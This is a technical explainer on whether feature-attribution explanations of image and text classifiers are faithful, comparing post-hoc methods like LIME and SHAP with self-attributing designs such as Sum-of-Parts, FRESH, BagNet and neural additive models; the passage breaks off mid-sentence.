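# Faithfulness guarantees in models that predict only from selected groups of input features, and their use in debugging

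## What a faithful explanation is and why debugging needs one

An image classifier is a neural network that takes a photograph and returns one label from a fixed list. The label comes with no reason, and people can't read one from the millions of numbers inside the network. Interpretability researchers try to supply the reason, most often by marking the parts of the input that the prediction depended on. For most networks, a separate method marks these parts after the prediction. Other networks first select parts of the input, such as image patches or words, and then predict from those parts alone, so the selected parts are a step in the computation. Engineers use these markings to look for faults in the network, and for this the markings must be faithful, meaning that they reflect what the network computed.

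A classifier with two labels, waterbird and landbird, correctly labels a photograph of a duck on a lake as a waterbird. The engineer who has to approve the classifier wants to know whether it relied on the duck or the lake. She can't learn this from the label, since either would have led to it, or from a high test score, if nearly all the waterbirds in the test set are on water.

A well-known experimental counterpart to this case is Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Koh and colleagues built for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) by placing photographs of birds on backgrounds of water or land. According to *Just Train Twice* (2021), 95% of waterbirds in the training images appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land; only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. A network trained in the ordinary way reached 97.3% average test accuracy, but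 60.0% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. The link between background and label is a spurious correlation, meaning that it holds in most of the training data but not in general. A network that has learned this correlation fails on images where it does not hold. Researchers still use the dataset; *Mind the Tail* (2026), a study of how to pick training examples, gives a worst-group accuracy of 52.3% after training on a randomly chosen subset.

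Sagawa and colleagues could compute the 60.0% because they had added the backgrounds themselves and knew which image had which. An engineer with ordinary photographs has no background labels, and she would have to suspect that the model was relying on the water before she thought to collect them. She uses an explanation because it might point to a fault that nobody has thought to test for.

To make her question precise, she cuts the photograph into patches, say a grid of 14 by 14. Each patch is a *feature*, a unit of the input that she can keep or remove. A *mask* is a list of zeros and ones, one per patch. A one keeps the patch, and a zero replaces it with a neutral fill such as grey. The network outputs a number for each label, called a class score or *logit*, and predicts the label with the highest one. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities. A *feature attribution*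 assigns each patch a number for its contribution to one class score, and people usually view it as a heat map laid over the photograph.

### Faithful and plausible

Suppose the heat map highlights the duck. Most people would find that convincing, because they would have looked at the duck too. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation *plausible* if it convinces people and *faithful* if it accurately reflects the model's reasoning process. An explanation can be either one without being the other. It can even be true of the world and still be unfaithful. The duck does make this a picture of a waterbird, but the model may have reached the same conclusion in another way, a possibility that *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) points out for explanations in general.

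An explanation can help people without being faithful to the model, so helpfulness is a poor test of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg give an invented example in which a system highlights random content words in a text whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users learn to distrust predictions that come with highlighted punctuation, and they make better decisions, even though the highlighting has nothing to do with how the model decided. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want human judgement kept out of tests of faithfulness altogether. If people could see whether an explanation matched the model, they would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

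Explanations also differ in where they come from. A *post-hoc* explanation comes from a separate procedure applied afterward to a model that was not built to provide one. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022) contrasts this with intrinsic explanations. The standard example is a small decision tree, where the conditions on the path from root to leaf are the reason for the prediction because the tree uses nothing else to make it. *Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2025) extends this idea to large networks. Its model makes one prediction from each of several groups of patches and outputs their weighted sum, so the groups and weights that the engineer sees are the ones that produced the output.

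Calling a model "inherently interpretable" does little on its own to show that its explanations are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that this claim needs checking like any other, and cite attention weights as an example. Many researchers treated these weights, the numbers a language network uses to mix information from different words, as a built-in explanation until several papers cast doubt on their faithfulness. A model like Sum-of-Parts has better support for the claim because its predicting part receives only the selected groups of features.

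### How post-hoc scores come about

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which queries the network without examining its internals. LIME first divides the photograph into super-pixels, contiguous areas of similar colour. It then draws many random masks, greys out the super-pixels that each mask removes, and records the network's output for each altered picture. Finally, it fits a linear model to these records, giving more weight to pictures close to the original and limiting how many coefficients can be nonzero. The model has one coefficient per super-pixel, and these coefficients are the attribution.

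LIME's explanations therefore describe the linear model. Fitting makes that model's error as small as possible, but not necessarily zero, and Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if the network is strongly non-linear even near the photograph, there may be no faithful explanation of this form. Super-pixels also can't express some reasons. If a network labels pictures "retro" because of their sepia tone, a list of present and absent areas won't show that. LIME can still find the right features. On simple classifiers that used at most ten words of a review, so that the right answer was known, it recovered more than 90% of the words that counted. But a linear fit should do well on models that simple, and with a deep network the engineer has no known right answer to check the explanation against.

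Gradient maps instead show the gradient of the waterbird logit with respect to each pixel, which is the rate at which the logit changes as that pixel changes slightly. In a linear model, these rates are exactly the coefficients. In a deep network, they describe the network's behaviour only on images very close to the photograph, and *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) notes that the network can saturate there. When an important feature has already pushed the score as far as it will go, a slight change to that feature barely affects the score, so its gradient is tiny.

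There is a more basic problem, which *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) sets out. The softmax depends only on differences between logits, so one can add the same function of the input to every logit without changing any probability. Let $b$ stand for the amount of duck in the picture and $w$ for the amount of water, and take a classifier that goes by the water alone:

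$$\text{waterbird} = 3w, \qquad \text{landbird} = 0.$$

The gradient of the waterbird logit is 3 for the water and 0 for the duck, which is correct because the prediction depends only on the water. Adding $10b$ to both logits leaves their difference at $3w$, so the predictions and the loss (the measure of error that training reduces) don't change. But the gradient for the duck is now 10, so the map highlights the duck.

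Nobody would write such a classifier by hand, but ordinary training does not favor the first version over the second, because it adjusts the network using only the loss. Taking the gradient of the loss avoids this problem, but not saturation. The argument alone does not explain why the gradient maps of trained networks usually look sensible when they could have looked like anything, which the paper goes on to address.

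### The two errors

If the network used the lake but the map marks the duck, the engineer can miss a fault. She sees what she hoped to see and approves the classifier, and the fault is discovered only when someone photographs a duck on a lawn. A false alarm occurs when the map marks the lake although the network used the duck. The engineer then collects pictures of ducks on lawns, or replaces a sound model with a worse one, to fix a fault that doesn't exist.

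Both errors cause problems, but a false alarm is easier to recover from. A map that wrongly highlights the lake leads to more testing, and a few dozen photos of ducks on lawns would show that the network doesn't need the lake. A map that wrongly highlights the duck leads to no testing, because nothing looks wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg make a similar point about a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. They say a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) repeats the warning for language models' written explanations, which can be persuasive and still obscure a spurious correlation.

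People act on these maps. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Before seeing any explanation, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After seeing LIME's maps, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The maps were right, so the students did well to follow them. They would presumably have followed a wrong map that highlighted the animal's face just as readily, but the experiment didn't test this.

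### What counts as a match

So far we have used "reports what the network computed" in place of a definition of faithfulness. Researchers have turned this phrase into several tests, which *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) collects and puts into a common notation. Here $f(x)$ is the class score of photograph $x$, $S$ is the set of features the explanation marks as important, $x_S$ is the photograph with only those features kept, and $x_{\setminus S}$ is the photograph with only those features blanked.

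*Sufficiency* means that the kept features are enough for the output, so $|f(x) - f(x_S)|$ should be small. Dasgupta and colleagues use the word for a stricter requirement, that any other input to which the explanation applies should also get the same prediction. If "contains a zebra" explains why a network labelled one landscape savannah, the network should label every landscape with a zebra savannah.

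*Comprehensiveness* measures whether the features left out of the explanation do not matter. The test blanks the marked features $S$ and runs the model on the others. The prediction should then change a lot, so $|f(x) - f(x_{\setminus S})|$ should be large.

A third test, which applies to scores rather than sets, is that the scores should *add up* to the output, or to the difference between the output and its value on a blank input. SHAP, a post-hoc method based on a game-theory rule for dividing a joint gain among players, meets this condition by design, while LIME does not. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) distinguishes this notion of importance from the more familiar one, in which a feature matters if changing it changes the output a lot.

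These statements mean different things, even though they sound alike. An example with two features is enough to show this. Suppose the network outputs 1 for waterbird if it finds a duck or water, and 0 if it finds neither. The photograph has both, so the output is 1.

| Features marked as important | Output with only these kept | Output with these blanked |
|---|---|---|
| duck | 1 | 1 |
| water | 1 | 1 |
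| duck and water | 1 | 0 |

All three explanations score perfectly on sufficiency. The duck alone and the water alone each get the worst possible score on comprehensiveness, because the one that remains is enough for the model to make the same prediction. Only the pair passes both tests, but it doesn't show that either one would have been enough.

Scoring each feature does not solve the problem either. SHAP gives the duck and the water one half each, which adds up to the output of 1, but 1 for the duck and 0 for the water would add up too, so the total does not determine how to divide it. Removing one feature at a time and recording the drop in output gives both features 0, as though the network used neither. A LIME-style linear fit that weights all four combinations of duck and water equally has a slope of one half for each feature and a constant of one quarter, so it predicts an output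 of 1.25 for this photograph instead of 1.

Jacovi and Goldberg trace the problem to an assumption behind heat maps in general, that each part of the input contributes independently of the others. This assumption fails for an "or". The disagreement also appears in measurements on real networks. You and colleagues report that Sum-of-Parts beat every method they compared it with on all their tasks when they inserted high-scoring features into a blank input, but that some methods did better on some tasks when they deleted such features from the full input. Subhash and colleagues stress that the results of all such tests also depend heavily on the value that replaces a removed feature.

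Whether an engineer finds a fault depends on which test she uses. The "or" network predicts "waterbird" when it sees either a waterbird or water. It labels a duck on a lawn correctly, and an explanation that marks only the duck passes the sufficiency test. But the network also labels a sparrow in front of a lake a waterbird. To find this fault, the engineer has to test whether water alone is enough to produce the label.

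## What restricting the input guarantees

The engineer can run that test by hand, blanking everything in the photograph except the water. She can also build a network that always predicts from selected groups of features, as Sum-of-Parts does. If one group contains only water and the network predicts "waterbird" from it, she can see the fault without having suspected it first.

You and colleagues call such a model a *self-attributing network*. Its output is a weighted sum of scores, and the network computes each score from a stated subset of the features:

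$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} c_i \cdot h(g_i \odot x)$$

Here $x$ is the photograph, written as a list of features, and each $g_i$ is a mask. The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication, which sets the removed patches to zero. The patches a mask keeps form a *group*. The *predictor* $h$ turns a masked photograph into a class score, and the *group weight* $c_i$ sets how much that score counts. A *mask generator* takes each whole photograph as input and produces new masks for it. With several classes, the formula holds for each class score separately.

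In the simplest case there is one mask with a weight of 1, so $f(x) = h(g \odot x)$. *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (Jain, Pinter and colleagues, 2020) describes a text classifier of this kind called FRESH. A first network, trained on full texts, scores the importance of every word. A simple rule keeps a fixed share of the highest-scoring words, and a second network, trained only on such extracts, makes the prediction. The importance scores can come from any method, even an unfaithful one, because the second network receives only the kept words. Even words picked at random would faithfully explain its prediction, though the predictions would probably be poor.

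### Additivity and invariance

Write $\alpha_i = c_i \cdot h(g_i \odot x)$ for the contribution of group $i$. The first property, *additivity*, is that the contributions sum exactly to the output:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} \alpha_i = \sum_{i=1}^{m} c_i \cdot h(g_i \odot x) = f(x)$$

The guarantee follows directly from the definition of $f$. The engineer reads the same numbers that the network added up, so the explanation has no fitting error, unlike LIME's linear model.

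Additivity alone guarantees little, because any network is additive if we treat the whole photograph as one group with a weight of 1. You et al. start from a broader class, self-explaining networks, which also sum their terms. Each term may depend on the entire input, so a term labelled "duck" could depend on the lake. Self-attributing networks differ in having a second property, *invariance*, which means that when the masks and weights are held fixed, changing a feature that is in no group doesn't change the output.

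To prove this, suppose two photographs $x$ and $x'$ agree on every feature that belongs to at least one group. For any mask $g_i$ and feature $j$, if $g_{ij} = 1$, the feature is in a group, so $x_j = x'_j$ and the masked values are equal. If $g_{ij} = 0$, both masked values are zero. So $g_i \odot x = g_i \odot x'$ for every $i$. The predictor therefore returns the same score for both photographs under each mask, and the same weights give the same sum.

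The proof assumes only that $h$ gives the same output for the same input, so Jain and colleagues can allow an arbitrarily complex predictor. The proof also works with a grey fill in place of zeros, provided that the fill doesn't depend on the removed patches. Filling the gaps with the average colour of the whole photograph would give the predictor a little information about the lake.

The same argument applies to each group separately, so the contribution $\alpha_i$ can't change when a feature outside group $i$ changes. This version is often more useful. In the model that You and colleagues built for ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes, each photograph has 196 patches and each mask keeps 20% of them, or 39. Five groups that did not overlap would cover 195 patches, leaving only one outside every group, but each contribution would still depend on only 39 patches.

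Invariance shows only which patches the predictor did not use. A patch inside a group may have decided the score, or the predictor may have ignored it. The marked patches pass the sufficiency test described earlier perfectly, because they reproduce the output exactly when the masks and weights are fixed. Comprehensiveness is not guaranteed, because if the engineer blanks every marked patch, the predictor receives an empty picture each time, and its waterbird score for an empty picture may not be low.

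### Two routes from a patch to the output

The proof holds the masks and weights fixed, but in use they vary because the mask generator takes the whole photograph as input. A patch can therefore affect the output directly, when it belongs to a group and the predictor receives its value, and also indirectly, by changing which masks the generator chooses. Where the weights also depend on the whole photograph, a patch can affect the output indirectly through them too. In Sum-of-Parts, the weights don't add a separate indirect effect, because the network computes them from the masked groups, so fixing the masks fixes the weights.

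A short calculation separates the two. Let $g$ stand for the masks and weights that go with photograph $x$, and $g'$ for those that go with an altered photograph $x'$. Let $F(x, g)$ be the output when the predictor receives $x$ through $g$. Then

$$f(x') - f(x) = \big[F(x', g) - F(x, g)\big] + \big[F(x', g') - F(x', g)\big]$$

The first bracket is the change due to the values, and the second is the change due to the choice of masks. If the engineer alters only patches that were outside every group, invariance makes the first bracket zero but does not limit the second.

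Suppose a photograph has four patches: the duck's head, its body, the lake and the sky. The predictor $h$ returns the waterbird logit minus the landbird logit, so a positive number means waterbird. The first group is the head and body, with a weight of 0.7, and the second is the lake, with a weight of 0.3. If $h$ returns 4.0 for the first group and 2.0 for the second, their contributions are 2.8 and 0.6, and the output is 3.4. The engineer can already see one problem, because $h$ classifies the lake alone as a waterbird.

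Now she replaces the sky with forest. She first keeps the old masks, then reruns the mask generator. The weights stay at 0.7 and 0.3 throughout to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Photograph | First group and its score | Second group and its score | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with sky | head and body, 4.0 | lake, 2.0 | 3.4 |
| Forest, old masks | head and body, 4.0 | lake, 2.0 | 3.4 |
| Forest, new masks | head, −1.5 | lake, 2.0 | −0.45 |

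With the old masks, nothing changes, as the proof requires. With the new masks, the first one drops the body. The predictor classifies the head alone as a landbird's, so the contributions become −1.05 and 0.6 and the label flips. The second explanation is as faithful as the first, since its contributions add up to the output of −0.45 and the predictor used only the two groups. But the forest, though still outside both groups, caused the whole drop of 3.85 by changing what the predictor received. An engineer who looked only at the groups would conclude that the forest had no effect.

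Jain and colleagues acknowledge that although their construction guarantees which part of a document the predictor used, it can't readily explain why that part was selected. In the worst case, the choice of patches itself reveals the label to the predictor, a problem known as *selection leakage*.

Leaving the second route open is also useful because a network often needs the context to find the object, as Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations*. A brown smudge is easier to recognise as a duck when there is water around it. Their model therefore uses the full image to find the relevant regions, then classifies the image from those regions alone. Using the same mask for every photograph would close the second route completely, but the mask couldn't adjust to where the duck is in each one.

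So if the lake is outside every group, the engineer can conclude only that the predictor did not use the water's appearance. The mask generator may still have used it, either to find the duck, which is harmless, or to determine how much of the duck to pass to the predictor, which might not be. The engineer cannot tell these cases apart by looking at the groups.

### Why the masks must be exactly zero or one

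Many networks use *soft* masks, whose entries can be any number between zero and one. In a heat map, a patch with a mask entry of 0.01 looks much like one removed by a hard mask, but its information still reaches the predictor. Suppose two pixels of the lake have brightness 200 and 180. Multiplying by 0.01 gives 2.00 and 1.80, and a predictor whose first layer multiplies by 100 restores the original values. Almost nothing is lost, because the usual 32-bit number format keeps about seven significant digits even for numbers this small.

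The invariance proof fails at the same place, because it requires the masked values to be equal even when $x_j$ and $x'_j$ differ, and then $0.01\,x_j \neq 0.01\,x'_j$. You et al. binarize their masks for this reason. Aniraj et al. started from a method that pushes its soft masks very close to zero or one, but still added a step to make them exactly zero or one, arguing that only truly discrete masks can fully prevent leakage.

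A small group weight doesn't cause this problem, because the predictor can't undo a weight applied after it has finished. If the lake's group has a weight of 0.01, it contributes 0.01 times its score, and the engineer sees that number.

Hard masks are more difficult to train. A slight change in a patch's importance score usually leaves the mask unchanged, so the gradient is zero and can't guide training. Aniraj and colleagues use a common workaround called the straight-through trick. The network predicts with the hard mask, but training adjusts the network using the gradient of the soft mask. The guarantee still holds because it concerns only what the predictor receives when it makes a prediction.

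### Masking the input and masking hidden states

A mask must also act on the photograph itself. Many networks apply it later, to the *hidden states*, the intermediate numbers that a network computes between its input and its output. Let $e$ be the part of the network that turns a photograph into a grid of hidden states, and $r$ the part that turns the grid into a class score. The two designs differ only in where the mask $g$ goes:

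$$\text{input masking: } r\big(e(g \odot x)\big), \qquad \text{hidden-state masking: } r\big(g \odot e(x)\big)$$

In the second design, $e$ processes the whole photograph before the mask is applied. Suppose a row of three patches has values $a$, $b$ and $c$, and a single layer replaces each value with the average of itself and its neighbours. The middle hidden state is then $(a+b+c)/3$. Even if the mask keeps only this state, the outer patches still affect it, and raising $a$ by 3 raises it by 1. If the mask instead sets the outer patches to zero in the input, the middle hidden state is $b/3$, and $a$ has no effect.

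Real networks mix far more than this. A convolutional network computes each hidden state from a small window of the layer below, often 3 by 3. After one such layer, a hidden state depends on 3 by 3 pixels, and after ten, it depends on 21 by 21. In deep networks the area can grow to cover the whole image, as *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) describes. *HM* (2022), a paper on outlining an object after seeing only a few examples, notes that one position in a late layer can hold information about both an elephant and its surroundings. Masking at that layer therefore keeps some of the surroundings and discards some of the elephant.

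In a transformer, the design behind most language models and many recent image classifiers, *self-attention* layers let each word or patch draw on all the others from the first layer on. Jain and colleagues point out that the hidden state at one word's position may therefore encode information from any word in the text. They call it misleading to explain a prediction by showing attention weights over the original words, since the weights apply to these hidden states.

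In *Masking Strategies for Background Bias Removal in Computer Vision Models*, Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2023) measured how much this matters. They trained networks to classify 200 bird species in ordinary photographs, then tested them on the same species in Waterbirds, with its substituted backgrounds. A separate network outlined the bird in each picture to provide the mask. They compared ViT-B, a vision transformer, with ConvNeXt-B, a convolutional network of about the same size. They trained only the final classification layer in the frozen versions and every layer in the fine-tuned versions.

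| Network | Accuracy with no masking | Hidden states masked | Input masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, frozen | 76.55% | 76.55% | 86.93% |
| ViT-B, fine-tuned | 68.36% | 74.76% | 88.81% |
| ConvNeXt-B, frozen | 65.96% | 77.95% | 80.10% |
| ConvNeXt-B, fine-tuned | 76.20% | 78.42% | 87.01% |

Masking the hidden states made no difference in the frozen transformer. In the frozen convolutional network, it worked nearly as well as masking the input, presumably because that network's late layers still keep information close to where it came from. Fine-tuning the convolutional network widened the gap between the two methods from 2 points to almost 9. In a smaller ConvNeXt, accuracy rose as the mask moved earlier, from 77.19% after the last stage to 81.22% one stage earlier and 87.95% on the image.

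These accuracies don't show that a network is faithful. But if masking the hidden states removed the background, the last two columns should be close, and in three of the four rows they aren't. Poor outlines probably aren't the cause, because Aniraj and colleagues also found a gap in their 2025 paper when they repeated the comparison on the two-label Waterbirds task using the birds' true outlines. Accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background was 97.2% with the input masked and 84.0% with the hidden states masked.

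A vision transformer can mask its input without painting over the removed patches. Each self-attention layer computes a score for how much patch $i$ should use information from patch $j$, and a softmax turns these scores into weights. Aniraj and colleagues add a term $M_{ij}$ to the score, which is minus infinity if the mask removes either patch and zero otherwise. Since the exponential of minus infinity is zero, no kept patch uses information from a removed one in any layer, and the predictor behaves as though the removed patches had never been in the photograph.

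*Towards Improved Input Masking* masks every layer of a convolutional network, beginning with the image, so that nothing from the removed region moves forward. This is difficult at the edge of the mask, where a window covers both kept and removed pixels. Discarding every such window would block the removed pixels, but the kept region would lose a strip at each layer and could soon disappear.

### What stays hidden inside a group

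The guarantee does not cover how the predictor uses the features within a group. Suppose a single mask keeps the duck and a strip of lake, and the predictor gives this group a score of 5. It might have used the duck, the water, or the way the two meet at the waterline. All three are consistent with the explanation, so the engineer still cannot tell which one the predictor relied on. Jain and colleagues note the same limit in FRESH, where they do not clearly understand how the predictor uses the text it receives.

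She could run LIME or a gradient map on the predictor with only this group as its input, but that would be another post-hoc explanation, with the weaknesses described earlier. She could also use smaller groups. If a group contains only water, its score can't come from the duck. But forcing the network to separate the duck from the water in every photograph would lose predictions that depend on both together.

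If groups overlap so that the duck's head is in two of them, the network provides a contribution for each group but none for the head itself. An engineer could produce a heat map by dividing each group's contribution equally among its patches, but the network does not make that division when it computes its prediction.

### The fidelity score

Researchers who want to compare self-attributing networks with post-hoc methods need a common measure. One that You and colleagues use is *fidelity*, which tests whether the parts of an explanation sum to the model's output. For each photograph, let $\hat{p}$ be the model's probabilities for the classes, $\mathrm{softmax}(f(x))$, and let $\tilde{p}$ be the probabilities that result from using the summed contributions in place of the logits, $\mathrm{softmax}(\sum_i \alpha_i)$. The score is the average, over photographs, of the Kullback–Leibler divergence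 between the two:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\hat{p}\,\|\,\tilde{p}) = \sum_{k} \hat{p}_k \log\frac{\hat{p}_k}{\tilde{p}_k}$$

The sum runs over the classes $k$. The divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different, so lower is better.

A self-attributing network has a fidelity score of 0 on every photograph. By additivity, $\sum_i \alpha_i = f(x)$, so $\tilde{p}$ and $\hat{p}$ are the same probabilities. You et al. note that this holds by design and leave these networks out of their table of fidelity scores. A score of 0 can confirm that the code adds up the contributions correctly, but it is not independent evidence of faithfulness, because every network of this form must score 0.

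On ImageNet, You and colleagues report fidelity scores of 0.015 for SHAP, 3.866 for LIME and 10.406 for GradCAM, which makes a heat map from a network's hidden states and their gradients. They conclude that post-hoc methods are not faithful to the model's prediction. But the order of these three largely follows what each method was built to do. SHAP's scores are meant to add up. LIME's linear model has a constant term, which a plain sum of feature scores leaves out. GradCAM shows which areas matter more than others, and its values aren't meant to add up, so multiplying a map by ten would change its fidelity score without changing the picture viewers see.

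The larger values mean little, because an explanation that gave every feature a score of zero for every class would get a better score than GradCAM's 10.406. All its sums would be zero, so $\tilde{p}$ would assign each of the 1,000 classes a probability of 0.001. The divergence from the model's probabilities could then be at most $\ln 1000$, or about 6.9 (about 10.0 if the logarithm is to base 2). GradCAM's maps plainly contain some information about where the network's evidence lies, so the score must be measuring something else, most likely the scale of the numbers.

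Many divisions of a logit have the same total, as in the earlier example of the duck and the water, so a worthless explanation can also get a perfect score. A method that assigned each class's full logit to the top left patch, and zero to the rest, would have a perfect fidelity of 0 on every photograph.

There may be no single right way to divide credit for a prediction among input features. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (Camburu, 2020) describes an invented model that rates film reviews. It returns 0.9 if the review contains "very good", otherwise 0.7 if it contains "nice", otherwise 0.6 if it contains "good", and 0 if it contains none of these. For a review that calls the film good and nice, the model returns 0.7. The game-theory rule behind SHAP gives 0.4 to "nice" and 0.3 to "good", because the model would have returned 0.6 for "good" without "nice". Another family of methods looks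 for the smallest set of words sufficient for the prediction, and returns only "nice". Camburu treats both as correct answers to different questions. Only the first can have a fidelity score, because a set of words has no numbers to sum.

The score is therefore a reasonable check on methods whose contributions are supposed to sum to the model's output, but it is unfair to use it to rank other methods. It also misses the failures that matter most for self-attributing networks. A network with soft masks, or with masks on its hidden states, can still produce contributions that sum exactly to its output, so its fidelity is 0 even though the lake affects every contribution.

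The engineer can test for this. She replaces the patches outside every group with random pixels, keeps the masks and weights fixed, and compares the two outputs. If the masks are hard and act on the input, the outputs must agree to within rounding error, and any larger difference means that excluded patches are reaching the predictor. She then runs the mask generator again on the altered photograph. Any further change in the output comes through the second route.

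## Single features, fixed patches, one subset or several groups

The formula for a self-attributing network does not specify how much of the photograph each term may use. A term could depend on a single pixel, a small square, or everything except the sky. Like small groups, small units make a contribution easy to trace but miss whatever depends on several parts together. Between 2019 and 2025, researchers built models whose terms use various amounts of the image between these extremes.

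### One small network per feature

Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Additive Models*, chose the smallest unit, a single feature. They worked with tables of data, such as hospital records with one column for age and another for the result of a blood test. Each column has its own small neural network, and the model adds up their outputs:

$$s(x) = \beta + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_K(x_K)$$

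Here $s(x)$ is the score for one row of the table, $f_i$ is the network that receives only column $i$, and $\beta$ is a constant. For yes-or-no questions, a logistic function turns the score into a probability. Training adjusts all the networks together to reduce the error of the summed prediction. Afterward, each network's average output over the training data is subtracted from that network and added to $\beta$, so that every network averages zero. Without this step, one could add 5 to one network's output and subtract 5 from another's without changing any prediction.

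In the terms used earlier, each mask keeps one feature, and neither the masks nor the weights change from one input to the next. There is no mask generator, so the second route from a feature to the output doesn't exist. Because each $f_i$ depends on one number, a graph can show the whole function. In a model of Californian house prices, for example, the graph for longitude jumps near San Francisco and Los Angeles. As Agarwal and colleagues say, these graphs are an exact description of how the model computes its predictions.

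An exact description of the model may still describe the world poorly. Small networks tend to learn smooth curves, so Agarwal and colleagues also designed a unit that can learn sudden jumps. On intensive-care records, models with the new units had more jumps in their graphs than models with standard units, but were about as accurate. A doctor therefore can't tell from either graph alone whether the risk of death really jumps at a certain blood value.

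The table gives their results on four datasets. The first two columns of numbers show the area under the precision-recall curve, where higher is better and 1 is perfect. The last two show root-mean-square error, where lower is better.

| Model | Intensive-care deaths | Card fraud | House prices | Credit scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic or linear regression | 0.791 | 0.975 | 0.728 | 4.344 |
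| Neural additive model | 0.830 | 0.980 | 0.562 | 3.490 |
| Additive model of boosted trees | 0.835 | 0.976 | 0.557 | 3.512 |
| Unrestricted neural network | 0.832 | 0.978 | 0.492 | 3.324 |
| Unrestricted boosted trees | 0.844 | 0.981 | 0.532 | 3.345 |

On the first two tasks, the additive model performed almost as well as the unrestricted network. On house prices, its error was 14% higher, presumably because location and income affect prices in combination. Surveys such as *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) still rank neural additive models above regression and shallow decision trees for accuracy.

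These tables have few columns, and each column means something to the people who use them. Agarwal and colleagues point out that an additive model is interpretable only if its features are. The brightness of pixel 20,417 is not interpretable, so its graph would be exact but useless to the engineer.

### Fixed patches

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, used square patches instead. They started from ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, and replaced many of its 3 by 3 windows with 1 by 1 windows. The smaller windows limit how far information spreads between layers, so each final hidden state depends on one small patch of the photograph. The patch is 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide, depending on the version, and the photograph is 224 pixels wide.

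The resulting model, BagNet, computes 2,048 numbers from each patch, and a linear layer turns them into one score per class. The model averages these scores over all the patches and applies the softmax. The groups are therefore square patches with equal weight, in the same places in every photograph. As in neural additive models, the input affects the prediction only through the groups' scores.

In 2019, the version with 17-pixel patches ranked the right label among its top five for 80.5% of ImageNet photographs, and the version with 33-pixel patches did so for 87.6%. The first result was about as good as that of AlexNet, a network from 2012, while older methods that counted hand-designed patch types had reached about 75%. These results showed that small patches carry much more information about the label than most people would have guessed, though far more accurate classifiers exist now.

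BagNet also revealed a fault of the kind our engineer is looking for, without anyone having to suspect it beforehand. Brendel and Bethge searched the validation photographs for each class's highest-scoring patches. For the tench, a large fish, many of these patches showed fingers in front of a greenish background, because people who catch a tench like to hold it up for the camera.

Fixed patches are limited because no term can combine distant parts of an image. If the duck's head and the waterline are 100 pixels apart, no 33-pixel patch contains both, so the model can only add their scores. Brendel and Bethge note that a picture of five loose wheels would give such a model more evidence for "bicycle" than a photograph of a bicycle. Their tests suggest that better networks do combine distant parts. They blanked several patches one at a time and then all at once, and compared the sum of the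 separate effects with the joint effect. For VGG-16, an older network, the two mostly agreed when the patches were more than 30 pixels apart. Deeper and more accurate networks showed larger differences.

### One subset, chosen for each input

FRESH, the text classifier described earlier, uses a single group of words, chosen separately for each document. Jain and colleagues scored each word's importance using either the first network's attention weights or its gradients. They then kept either the highest-scoring words, wherever these occurred, or the unbroken run of words with the highest total score.

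A separate network, the *extractor*, can be trained to predict which words the rule would keep. This did not improve results over using the rule directly, but the extractor can also be trained on examples in which people have marked the relevant words. These examples helped slightly on medical abstracts, but not on a reading comprehension task.

The main advance was to train the selector and the classifier separately. Earlier designs trained them together, which is difficult because hard masks have zero gradient. The table compares the best of four versions of FRESH with the better of two versions of one earlier design. The scores are macro F1, a measure of accuracy that counts all classes equally and has a maximum of 1.

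| Task | Share of words kept | Full text | FRESH | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of single sentences | 20% | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| News topics | 20% | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Medical abstracts | 10% | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| Film reviews | 30% | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Reading comprehension | 20% | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.64 |

FRESH's performance dropped most on single sentences, which average 17 words, so the classifier received only three or four words. Joint training was also erratic. On the same sentences, its score ranged from 0.47 to 0.84 over five runs that differed only in their random starting point, while the best version of FRESH stayed between 0.80 and 0.82.

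A good score doesn't show that the selection found the important words. Jain and colleagues gave people extracts from 100 film reviews and asked whether each review was positive or negative. People were right 92% of the time with FRESH's unbroken extracts and 84% of the time with unbroken extracts chosen at random. Random extracts work well here because film reviewers repeat their opinions.

### A small subset that should preserve the prediction

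Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*, look for the smallest subset of features that is enough for the prediction. They prove that finding it is NP-complete even when fixed values replace the other features, so no known method is fast in every case. Getting reasonably close to the smallest size is hard in the same sense. So instead of searching for a subset after training, they train the network to output one along with its prediction, a method they call *sufficient subset training*.

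The network has two outputs that share the same hidden layers. One is the usual set of class scores. The other gives each feature a number between 0 and 1, and the subset consists of the features that get at least 0.5. During training, the network processes each image twice, first complete and then with the features outside the subset altered. Training reduces the sum of three terms:

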